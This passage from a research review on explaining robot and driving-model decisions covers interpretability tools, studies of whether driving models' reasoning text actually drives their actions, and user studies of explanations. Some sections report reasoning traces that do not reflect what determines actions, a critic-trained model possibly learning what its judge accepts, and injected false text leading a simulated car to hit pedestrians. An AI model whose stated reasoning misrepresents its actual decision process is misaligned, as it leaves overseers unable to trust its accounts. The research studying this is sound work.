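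In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. Heat maps highlight the area around the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel. In the maze game Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers manipulated the score in four ways, which hurt the agent's performance by different amounts, yet the maps stayed much the same. The agent's behaviour depended on the score, but the maps did not show how. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

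### From pixels to internal activity

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers explaining robot models studied the network's internal activity instead. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to label these features. The lesson from heat maps applies here too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the usual quality scores were similar to those for trained models, so a high score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore scores features against events in the robot's behaviour that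 researchers can identify without the autoencoder.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested features by using them to reconstruct a robot model's activity and feeding the reconstruction back into the model. One set of autoencoders reproduced more than 95 percent of the variation in the activity of the model π0.5, after that activity was averaged across the steps of a planned movement. With this reconstruction, the model's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent.

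Grant and colleagues also recorded the activity in some of the model's layers during one task, then injected it while the model faced another scene with another instruction. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, π0.5 repeated the movement from the recorded task. In a test on a real arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres away. In all 50 runs, the arm still reached for the old position and grasped the wrong block or empty air. The replaced layers apparently held a path to a place, not a general idea of the task. An explanation such as "I was reaching for the soup" may therefore attribute more to these layers than they contain. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1 percent in SmolVLA and 57.0 percent in GR00T N1.5, so the researchers did not find a rule that covers all robot models.

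### Reasoning that improves driving and reasoning that decides

A reasoning trace is far easier to read than a table of internal features, but Foutter and colleagues point out that training usually rewards functional reasoning, which improves performance, rather than faithful reasoning. They compared two saved versions of the driving model Alpamayo on 200 scenes, one trained on annotated examples and the other also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then recorded which version planned a path closer to the actual one.

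The later version's steering improved most reliably when its text was also better. But its path improved even in scenes where both versions' texts misdescribed the road, and in some where the earlier version had written the better text. Driving can evidently improve without the reasoning improving. The study split 200 scenes into several groups, which were too small to show how often this happens. Even if good text and good driving had always occurred together, that would not have shown that the text determined how the car drove.

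Foutter and colleagues illustrate what would show it with a fallen tree that blocks the car's lane. The model looks at the scene, $o$, and describes it in $z_1$: a tree is in the way, and the next lane is clear. It gives a justification, $z_2$, and a decision, $z_3$, to change lanes. Finally it outputs a path, $a$. The model is mechanistically faithful if the scene affects the path only through this chain of text. To test this, someone overwrites one step, $z_k$, with a different text, $z'_k$, and lets the model continue:

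$$p\bigl(a \mid do(z_k = z'_k),\, o,\, z_{<k}\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}\,\sim\, p(\cdot \mid z'_k)}\bigl[\,p(a \mid z_K)\,\bigr]$$

The "do" means that someone imposes the change from outside. The scene $o$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the new text alone must determine what follows. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn even if the camera shows no reason for one.

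Taken literally, this is too strict for any usable car. The words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is, so the model has to use the image again to draw its path. In practice, researchers test whether the path changes in the direction of the edit.

Removing the tree from the image is a different test. A faithful policy should then stay in its lane, but so should a policy that steers from the camera image alone and writes about the tree without using that text to decide. The test can therefore show that the tree mattered, but to find out whether the text mattered, researchers have to leave the tree in the image and rewrite the text.

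### Five checks and what they miss

Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical to optimise directly during training. They use behavioural faithfulness instead, which a judge can assess from the scene, the text and the path. It consists of five yes-or-no checks:

- The description matches the scene.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
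- The path carries out the decision.
- The path also fits the justification.

Each check, $R$, is worth 1 if the trace passes and 0 if it fails. The score is their product:

$$F = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

A single failure makes $F$ zero. If the model describes the tree correctly, decides to change lanes and then plans a path into the tree, its score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0.

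Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always has $F = 1$ if the judge makes no mistakes, because each step comes from the one before it. But a policy with $F = 1$ may not be mechanistically faithful, because a network can compute its path without using the text and still write an account that passes all five checks.

The proof of necessity also has a gap, because it assumes that the model draws sensible conclusions. A car might brake because its text mentions a speed bump that does not exist. The text would fail the check against the scene, even though it gives the real reason for braking. $F$ therefore measures whether the reasoning is correct as well as whether it is faithful.

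### Whether a learned critic can certify an explanation

To apply the five checks to thousands of traces, Foutter and colleagues had Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples. Its labels matched the majority label of four human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of a sample of 100 traces, depending on the check. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce Gemini's labels, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 87 percent. They included both Pinocchio's labels and path accuracy in the reward for a driving model.

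The critic-trained model's traces were consistent in 61 percent of ordinary scenes, compared with 43 percent for a version rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5 percent for a version rewarded for reasoning like an expert's. The reported faithfulness gains of 18 and 4 percent over these two versions are in percentage points. The critic-trained model's path error was less than 4 percent larger than that of the version trained only on paths.

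Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6 percent of them, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. They report this as a 1.6-fold gain, but the difference is about five scenes versus three, which could easily be chance.

Gemini labelled the critic's training data, scored the finished models, edited the hazard scenes and judged the responses to them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what Gemini accepts. The critic's weaknesses also seem to have carried over to the model trained with it. The critic was least accurate on the two checks that involve the scene description, and the model did worse on both than the version rewarded for expert-like reasoning.

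Another study shows that results can depend heavily on which model is the judge. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a monitor that flags incorrect reasoning in Alpamayo 1.5. It caught 86.4 percent of the traces that Claude Opus 5 judged incorrect, and 71.2 percent of those that GPT-5.6 Sol judged incorrect on a random subset of 100 scenes.

Even a more accurate judge could not confirm that the explanation influenced the car's path, because the scene, the text and the path would look the same to it either way. A judge is still useful for rejecting bad traces. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) instead intervenes on the reasoning of models that answer questions about images. It removes one step at a time, asks the question again, and counts how often a right answer becomes wrong.

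### What happens when researchers edit the text

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that driving benchmarks usually score behaviour without checking the reasoning, and calls for more interventions. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such interventions on the driving models ORION and Alpamayo in a simulator. As a control, they reinserted each model's own text and confirmed that nothing changed.

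ORION's text influenced its driving, but apparently not through the text's meaning. Its text and actions usually agreed, which made it look like the more faithful model. Inserting a text that had originally accompanied braking shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. But shuffling the words of that text had almost the same effect, at 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the distance by 0.846 metres.

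Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its own text less often, partly because the text kept calling for braking when the car was already moving very slowly. The meaning of the text still affected its plans. Mentioning an imaginary car shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.391 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. On one route, Alpamayo wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there and got stuck in all four trials. When its text was replaced with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. The text about imaginary obstacles would have failed a check against the scene, but it was probably part of the reason the car stopped.

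A car that acts on its text can be misled by false text. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting the message that the road was clear, Alpamayo hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper bounds because the simulator's images differ from the real footage in Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely on text more than it would on a real road.

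On real footage, the effects were indeed modest. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared each edit with a harmless paraphrase, to separate the effect of changing the meaning from the effect of changing the wording. Alpamayo 1.5 again responded to meaning, but the strongest edit moved its path only 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. ORION and another model, AutoVLA, reacted mainly to whether they had normal text at all.

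Manalu and colleagues also ran the equivalent of the fallen-tree test. They erased objects mentioned in the models' reasoning and reran the models. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always match the new text. In unedited scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side stated in its text in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. Agreement was again higher for the model that was less sensitive to meaning. The Alpamayo figure may understate agreement a little, because the researchers looked only at where the path ended, and a car that steers around a truck may return to its lane. Still, there is much better evidence that Alpamayo's text affects its speed than that it affects which side the car takes.

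Karnik and colleagues found even less connection in DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes with different reasoning texts:

| Text given to the model | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86 |
| Correct reasoning | 89 |
| Its own reasoning with the stated action reversed | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| No text | 91 |

With 100 episodes each, these differences may be noise, but if the text controlled the arm, reversing it should have caused many failures. In a larger test, when the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated 9 percent of the time and the opposite way 15 percent of the time. Otherwise it barely moved, which is not always a contradiction, since a closed gripper cannot close again. When Karnik and colleagues used their monitor to correct the reasoning as the model wrote it, the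 arm's success rate stayed at about 78 percent. The same technique reduced Alpamayo's collision rate in difficult scenes from 15.3 to 10.7 percent.

In the study with the largest effect, however, the decisions did depend on the stated reasoning. When Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, a standard accuracy score for its navigation decisions fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent. This is hard to reconcile with *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), which found that driving plans changed little without reasoning text and concluded that the text was a by-product. But as Manalu and colleagues point out, that study compared models trained with and without reasoning, which cannot show whether a particular model uses the text it writes. The answer probably differs between models, so each one needs its own test.

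Lin and colleagues then reversed the order, having the model choose its action first and explain it afterwards. It performed better in both driving and robot manipulation. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) likewise uses reasoning text to shape what a model learns but does not require it when the robot acts. Text that comes after the action cannot have caused it, but it can still be faithful, like the delivery robot's sentence about the fire door. Rewriting that sentence would not show why the robot turned, so researchers have to test the explanation by changing the map entry instead.

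## Tests with people: prediction, repair, trust and preference

A stated reason can pass all of these checks and still be useless to the porter, so researchers also have to test it with people. In the least demanding test, people choose which of two explanations they prefer. Rating scales are slightly more demanding. In harder tests, people predict what the system will do, or what it would do if something changed. The most demanding tests measure how well people do the task itself.

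### Preferences and ratings

A preference shows which explanation people would rather receive. This matters in practice because a porter who dislikes a robot's explanations may stop listening to them. But a preference doesn't show that the porter has understood anything. Porters could easily prefer the false answer about the cleaning trolley to the true one about the map, since a blocked corridor is a more familiar reason for a detour than an outdated map entry.

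In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) measured preferences, ratings and predictions in one experiment. Their robot takes part in group conversations and decides whom to address and what kind of remark to make. One version of its neural network makes this decision in stages, such as choosing whether to address one person or the whole group, and whether to raise something new or respond. A flat version chooses the addressee and the kind of remark in a single step. The researchers trained decision trees to imitate both versions and used the trees to produce explanations.

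Twenty people watched video clips of the robot online. When they saw both explanations for the same clip and chose which fitted the robot's behaviour better, they picked the staged one 45 times out of 80, the flat one 23 times, both seven times and neither five times. The preference for staged explanations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. Staged explanations averaged 3.59 on a standard satisfaction scale, compared with 3.34 for flat ones, and 4.28 on the researchers' own questions, compared with 4.18. The claim in the paper's abstract that people rated the staged explanations as more helpful is stronger than these results support.

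*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) provides scales for satisfaction and trust. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) describes the satisfaction scale's eight questions, which cover whether an explanation is understandable, satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete, useful, accurate and trustworthy. Satisfaction here means the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. A designer can learn what to change from a low score for detail. But a porter who has not looked into the short corridor can't judge whether the trolley answer is accurate, so a high score mostly shows that an explanation seemed clear and believable.

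Scales with many questions also make it easier to find a difference by chance. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three ways of explaining how a robot avoids obstacles. People rated the robot as more dependable with one design than with another, with a p-value of 0.047. This is the probability of a difference at least that large if the designs were equal, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant. After correction for the number of comparisons, the value rose to 0.134. The same design also scored higher than the third for usefulness and satisfaction, and that difference remained significant after correction, at 0.046.

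People may also rate a robot differently simply because it talks. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people videos of two simulated robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses. People found robots that explained their moves more lively and human-like than robots that only announced them, but no more competent or intelligent. A neural network chose the moves, and a separate program justified them afterwards with twelve hand-written rules. If people had rated the explaining robots as more competent, they would have credited them with reasoning that had not produced the moves.

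### Predicting what the robot will do

A good score in forward simulation shows that people can anticipate the system in situations like the ones tested. But researchers have to make sure the explanation does not contain the answer. Anyone who reads "I am taking the long corridor because the fire door is locked" can predict which corridor the robot will take. Nigro and colleagues avoided this problem by pausing each clip just before the robot spoke and hiding the parts of the explanation that named the type of remark and whom it was for.

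Participants predicted the robot's behaviour about equally well with the staged explanation, the flat one and no explanation. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because each person made only four predictions with an explanation and four without, and several remarks would often have been reasonable. Still, it provides no evidence that people learned more about the robot from the explanations they preferred.

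Researchers should also compare people's predictions with a simple guess. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and asked the rest about 16 household tasks from published tests of robot models. For each task, people saw some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure from that similar task. They then watched a video of a real attempt.

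Each kind of information made people feel better informed. The success rate on a similar task was the most popular, with 84 percent calling it useful, but only the estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved predictions. People given that estimate were right 61.9 percent of the time. They would have done better by always predicting success, since the robots succeeded about 66 percent of the time on average and the researchers sampled videos of successes and failures at each task's real rate. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred their predictions from a question about confidence and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

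Higher estimated success rates rightly made people more confident, but perhaps too confident. When people gave the highest confidence rating, the estimated success rate averaged only about 76 percent. The estimates were also more accurate than a real robot could guarantee, because Sheidlower and colleagues took them from actual test results and presented them as the robot's own.

In counterfactual simulation, people predict what the system would do if something were different. For example, they might be asked whether the delivery robot would still take the long corridor at half past six if its map listed the fire door as unlocked. A porter who knows only that the robot goes the long way every evening could do well at forward simulation but would probably get this question wrong. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe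 an earlier experiment by Lage and colleagues that tested both kinds of prediction and also asked people to verify a system's response.

Correct answers to counterfactual questions are stronger evidence that people know what a decision depends on, but some may come from common sense. Most people would guess that a robot takes the shorter route when a door is open, even without an explanation. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that gets no explanations, and some questions about cases where the system does something surprising. They also have to find the correct answers by running the system under the changed conditions. If they took the answers from the explanation and it was wrong, people who believed it could be marked correct.

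### When people make the decision themselves

Prediction tasks force people to study the explanation, but at work people are trying to get something else done and may barely look at it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how much this matters. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time explained its answers by either showing four meals it considered similar or listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

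In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them received advice with an explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Examples (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
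| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

People making the decision preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although the examples helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes. Scores on the prediction task did not show this difference. Oddly, a designer would have picked the more helpful explanation by relying on preferences from the prediction task rather than from the real decision.

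The explanations helped overall. People were right 46 percent of the time on their own, 68 percent with unexplained advice and 74 percent with explained advice. But they would have done just as well by always following the AI's advice.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal was due to mental effort. People in the prediction task had to work through the explanations, and found the ingredient lists more demanding than the examples, while people making their own decisions could skip that work and accept the advice. A third study, with 11 people, weakly supports this account. Participants made the decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the examples, as did most people in the prediction task.

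This was one task with a simulated AI, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

### Trust in a correct robot and a faulty one

Researchers can tell whether people's trust is calibrated only if they test it with both a correct robot and a faulty one. Suppose porters review 100 good routes from a delivery robot with a correct map and 100 bad routes from one with a faulty map. They can accept a route or check it first. Checking a good route wastes one minute, and accepting a bad one wastes five.

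| | Correct robot: routes accepted | Faulty robot: routes accepted | Minutes wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30 + 150 = 180 |
| With explanations | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 10 + 250 = 260 |

The explanations raise acceptance by 20 percentage points for both robots, and the porters waste 80 more minutes. They are no better at telling the robots apart, because the gap in acceptance is 40 points with or without explanations. A study that reported only average trust would show an increase from 50 to 70 percent, which might look like a success. A study of the correct robot alone would show that the explanations saved 20 minutes.

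The outcome depends on how often the robots are wrong. If more than five in six routes were good, the same general increase in trust would save time on balance. But a notice that the robots are usually right could have the same effect, and the porters would still miss more of the bad routes.

Buçinca and colleagues' results can be read in the same way. Their question had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. With ingredient lists, people agreed with 81 percent of the AI's correct recommendations and 52 percent of its incorrect ones, a gap of 29 points. With examples, they agreed with 78 percent and 37 percent, a gap of 41 points. Their trust was therefore better calibrated with examples, even though they rated their trust in the AI higher with ingredient lists (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.44).

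False explanations can raise trust even more. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed its bias.

### Explaining a failure so that people can fix it

When a robot gets stuck, researchers can measure whether an explanation helps someone get it moving again. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied a simulated robot that carried objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Seventy people without specialist knowledge first saw six failures with no explanation. They then saw twelve more, and for each one had to identify the cause and suggest a solution. Depending on their group, they received one of the following:

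- no explanation
- the failed action, such as "Robot could not find the object"
- the failed action and its cause, for example that something was hiding the object
- the failed action and the last step the robot had completed
- all three pieces of information

People diagnosed failures better when explanations included the cause than when explanations left it out or when they got no explanation. Explanations with the cause also helped people find solutions, compared with no explanation. The evidence for including the last completed step is weaker. Explanations that mentioned it did better than no explanation, but Das and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over explanations that left it out. The fullest version was especially useful for failures inside the robot's hardware or software, which people could not see.

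In a second experiment with 41 people, Das and colleagues tested explanations that a neural network generated for failures in an office. People diagnosed failures about as well with these as with hand-written explanations. The improvement in finding solutions, compared with no explanation, narrowly missed statistical significance. These results probably overstate how well the network performs, because the researchers trained ten versions and chose the one that did best on the same office failures they then showed to participants.

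Suggesting a solution on a website is easier than carrying it out. Khanna and colleagues had 55 people help a real robot put household objects on a shelf, with planned failures for nine of the 16 objects. In its shortest explanations, the robot said it could not pick something up and asked the person to hand it over. Longer explanations added the cause, such as the object not fitting in the robot's gripper, and the longest also mentioned the last completed step. Some people heard the same level of detail in all four rounds, while others heard explanations that got shorter.

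People's success in fixing a problem depended on both the type of failure and the explanation. Their satisfaction depended partly on what the robot had told them in earlier rounds, so a rating from someone who hears an explanation once may poorly predict how people will feel after hearing it every day.

*RFM-HRI* (2026) asked people what they wanted from a medical robot that failed while fetching items. Most (63.9 percent) preferred a spoken account of the problem, and preferences did not differ significantly between types of failure. Khanna and colleagues used different robots and tasks, but the contrast with their results suggests that people may want the same explanation for failures they are not equally able to fix.

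The effect of an explanation can be hard to isolate even in experiments with real failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a person and a robot assemble a puzzle together. One version of the robot carries on after a mistake as if nothing had happened, and the other explains what went wrong. After planning and grasping mistakes, the second version also starts to correct the problem, so people might prefer it for the repair rather than the explanation.

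Success also depends on what the listener already knows. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, created an online game in which people read a robot's request for help and try to carry it out. The "expert" group saw labels or other reference information that the "novice" group did not. For instance, the robot might ask players to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak", and only the experts could see those names on the parts.

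With requests written by people, experts succeeded 76.2 percent of the time and novices 47.9 percent, even though the writers knew that some listeners might lack information. Novices did better at repairs when the request described a part's colour or shape as well as naming it. Ekpo and colleagues ran a separate study of requests written by language models, in which experts succeeded 73.9 percent of the time and novices 57.5 percent. Because the studies were separate, the smaller gap does not establish that language models write better requests. Success depended on the listener's expertise in both studies, so it is a mistake to report a single success rate for an explanation without saying who received it.

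### Telling people what the robot is unsure of

People can also use explanations to correct what a robot has learned. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, worked with a robot arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee from human demonstrations. The robot gives each path $\tau$ a score based on features $\phi_i$, such as its distance from a laptop, and has to infer how much weight $\theta_i$ the person gives to each one. If someone's demonstrations pass the laptop at very different distances, they might not care about the laptop, or they might have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues represent the two possibilities separately:

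$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is how reliably the person attended to feature $i$. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, the demonstrations fit any value of $\theta_i$ equally well, so the robot can't learn whether the feature matters. The method looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. The robot then names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. For example, it says that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop.

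Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current attempt first, or named the feature it was unsure of. The researchers scored the robot's chosen paths using the correct weights. On a normalised scale, performance improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when people watched its attempt first.

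However, people did not prefer the explanation, even though they taught the robot better with it. Five chose the explanation, five chose watching the robot's attempt, and two chose no guidance. They also reported no significant difference in workload. With HiBRIDGE, people preferred explanations that did not measurably improve their predictions. A preference test would have misled the designers in both cases, although both samples were small.

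The better demonstrations accounted for only part of the improvement. When the robot had named a feature, the researchers could assume that people were attending to it and give it a high $\beta_i$ during learning. Without this adjustment, performance in the explanation condition fell by 0.017, much as it did in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation probably helped most by justifying the assumption about what people were attending to. People reported focusing on the feature that the robot had named, while those who had watched its attempt often misidentified the problem.

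The researchers also made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so their experiment can't show whether people would notice if the robot asked for help with the wrong one.

### Measuring what people know about a robot's goals

To correct a robot, people need to understand what it is currently trying to achieve. Many robots have a reward function, a formula that gives points for good outcomes and takes them away for bad ones. Sanneman and Shah proposed four ways to measure how well someone understands it:

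- People describe in their own words what the robot considers and how important each factor is.
- They pick the relevant features from a list and give each one a weight.
- They choose the best of several paths.
- They demonstrate the path that they think is best by the robot's standards.

The first two measures compare people's features and rankings with the robot's. They divide the number of correct items by the number of different items on either list, so people lose points for both omissions and wrong additions. The third is the percentage of correct choices. The fourth compares the reward for the person's path, $R(\xi^H)$, with the reward for the best path, $R(\xi^*)$:

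$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

These measures can give conflicting results even when scored correctly. Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 points for delivering a parcel and has the same penalties for distance and collisions as before. The long corridor is then worth 11.5 points and the short one 10. A porter knows exactly what the robot gains and loses points for, but underestimates the risk of a collision in the short corridor and expects the robot to go that way. The porter gets full marks on the first two measures, zero on a question about which corridor is best, and 1 − 1.5/11.5 = 0.87 for demonstrating the short route.

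Another porter believes that the robot likes carpet, which only the long corridor has. This porter scores zero on prediction and repair but gets full marks on trust and preference. Those two high scores could fall if someone carpeted the short corridor and the robot still took the long one.

Sanneman and Shah also suggest adding the four scores together. The first porter would get 2.87 and the second 2, but these totals would not show that the first needs better information about the corridors and the second has misunderstood the robot's goal.

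## Why explanations are said to be contrastive

Tests with people can show which of two explanations works better, but designers still have to decide what an explanation should contain. Miller complained in 2017 that most designers relied on intuition, although philosophers and psychologists had studied for decades how people explain things to each other. Miller's survey, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, draws on more than 250 works from those fields.

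### Four findings about how people explain

Miller concluded that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. For example, a porter who asks why a delivery robot took the long corridor wants to know why it didn't take the short one.

People also expect to hear a few causes, not all of them. The psychologist Denis Hilton took a story about a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, and drew the causal chain behind it. The chain contained over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant, but people mention very few when they explain the accident.

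Causes satisfy people more than probabilities do. If a student asks why they got 50 percent in an exam, it won't help much to say that most students got about the same. A reason for the low marks would be better, and a reason for this student's mark would be better still. A porter would probably be just as dissatisfied with a robot that answered, "I take the long corridor on most evenings." Miller concludes that a statistic makes a poor answer without a cause behind it, though he doesn't dismiss likelihood. This also depends on the question, since the fact that a bag contains only red balls explains why someone drew a red ball from it, but not why that ball is red.

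Finally, people explain things in conversation, and choose what to say based on what they think the listener already believes. Miller illustrates this with an invented dialogue about a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. A person asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. When the person asks how it knows that there are eight, the program highlights the legs in the picture. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites its training data. A complete printout of the program's reasoning might contain all three answers, but Miller would call that causal attribution, not explanation, because the person would have to find the relevant parts alone.

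### The evidence for contrast

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, called contrast perhaps the most important finding of the survey. The main argument for it is that people tend to ask why when something violates their expectations, and the foil is then whatever they expected. The explainer can also tell from the foil which part of the system the listener has misunderstood.

Some experiments support the claim that explanations are contrastive. Chin-Parker and Cantelon, whose work Miller reviews, asked some people to describe particular robots and others to explain why robots belonged to a certain category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained concentrated on the features that set the category apart.

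Hilton and Slugoski argued that people pick out abnormal conditions as explanations. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, but it also could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere. People cite the seals rather than the oxygen because oxygen is present at every launch, so it does not distinguish Challenger from the shuttles that flew safely. Later experiments supported Hilton and Slugoski's model. Lim and Dey found similar evidence among software users, who often asked "why not?" questions about applications that respond to their surroundings.

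This is good evidence that people use a contrast when the situation offers one, but weaker evidence that every why-question contains a contrast. That claim rests mostly on philosophical argument. Miller did not tally results for and against, so the number 250 is not a count of supporting studies. Miller presented a smaller group of works, selected for how current and relevant they were.

### From causal histories to differences

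David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes the causal history of any event as long and complicated, so an explainer needs some way to choose which part to tell. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) argued in *Making a Difference* that this choice depends largely on the foil, the alternative with which the event is compared. Asked about a famine in India, a local farmer may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to store food. Both can be right, because the farmer is comparing this year with other years and the official is comparing India with other countries. Khalifa, another philosopher who defends the contrastive view, points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than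 in biology.

In 1980, Bas van Fraassen gave such questions a general form, which Miller summarises. A why-question has a topic $P$ and a contrast class $X$, the set of alternatives under consideration. The answer has the form "$P$ in contrast to the rest of $X$ because $A$". Anyone who gives this answer assumes that $P$ is true, that the other members of $X$ are false, and that $A$ is true and relevant. The form does not specify what makes $A$ relevant.

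Lewis proposed, as a test for relevance, that an explanation of why $P$ happened rather than $Q$ should cite a cause of $P$ that would not have been a cause of $Q$ if $Q$ had happened. Lewis gave the example of going to Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had sent an invitation. Having good friends at Monash was also a cause, but it doesn't explain the choice, because Lewis had good friends at Oxford too.

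Lipton found a flaw in this test. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass it, because that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford.

Lipton's alternative, which Miller quotes from a paper of 1990, is the difference condition. An answer to "Why $P$ rather than $Q$?" must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". One part of this difference is a cause of $P$. The other is "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". Miller writes the two tests side by side, with an arrow for "causes":

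$$\text{Lewis:}\quad c \rightarrow P,\; c \not\rightarrow Q,\quad c \in H_P,\; c \notin H_Q$$

$$\text{Lipton:}\quad c \rightarrow P,\; c' \rightarrow Q,\quad c \in H_P,\; c' \notin H_{\text{not-}Q}$$

Here $H_P$ is the history that led to $P$, $H_Q$ is the history that $Q$ would have had, and $H_{\text{not-}Q}$ is the actual history, in which $Q$ did not occur. In the example, $c$ is the invitation from Monash and $c'$ is one from Oxford. If Oxford also sent an invitation, $c'$ is part of the actual history, so the Monash invitation fails Lipton's test, as it should.

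The delivery robot's answer passes because its map listed the long corridor as open and had no corresponding entry for the short one. Citing the parcel's address fails because the address would have been the same by either route.

Lipton took the idea from the logic of controlled experiments, in which researchers compare a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. As a result, the test's main weakness is that it works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. If someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, the answer is that the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer where a corresponding event was missing. Lipton also left open what makes an event "corresponding", and what to say when fact and foil differ in several ways, as they nearly always do.

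### A definition that a program can apply

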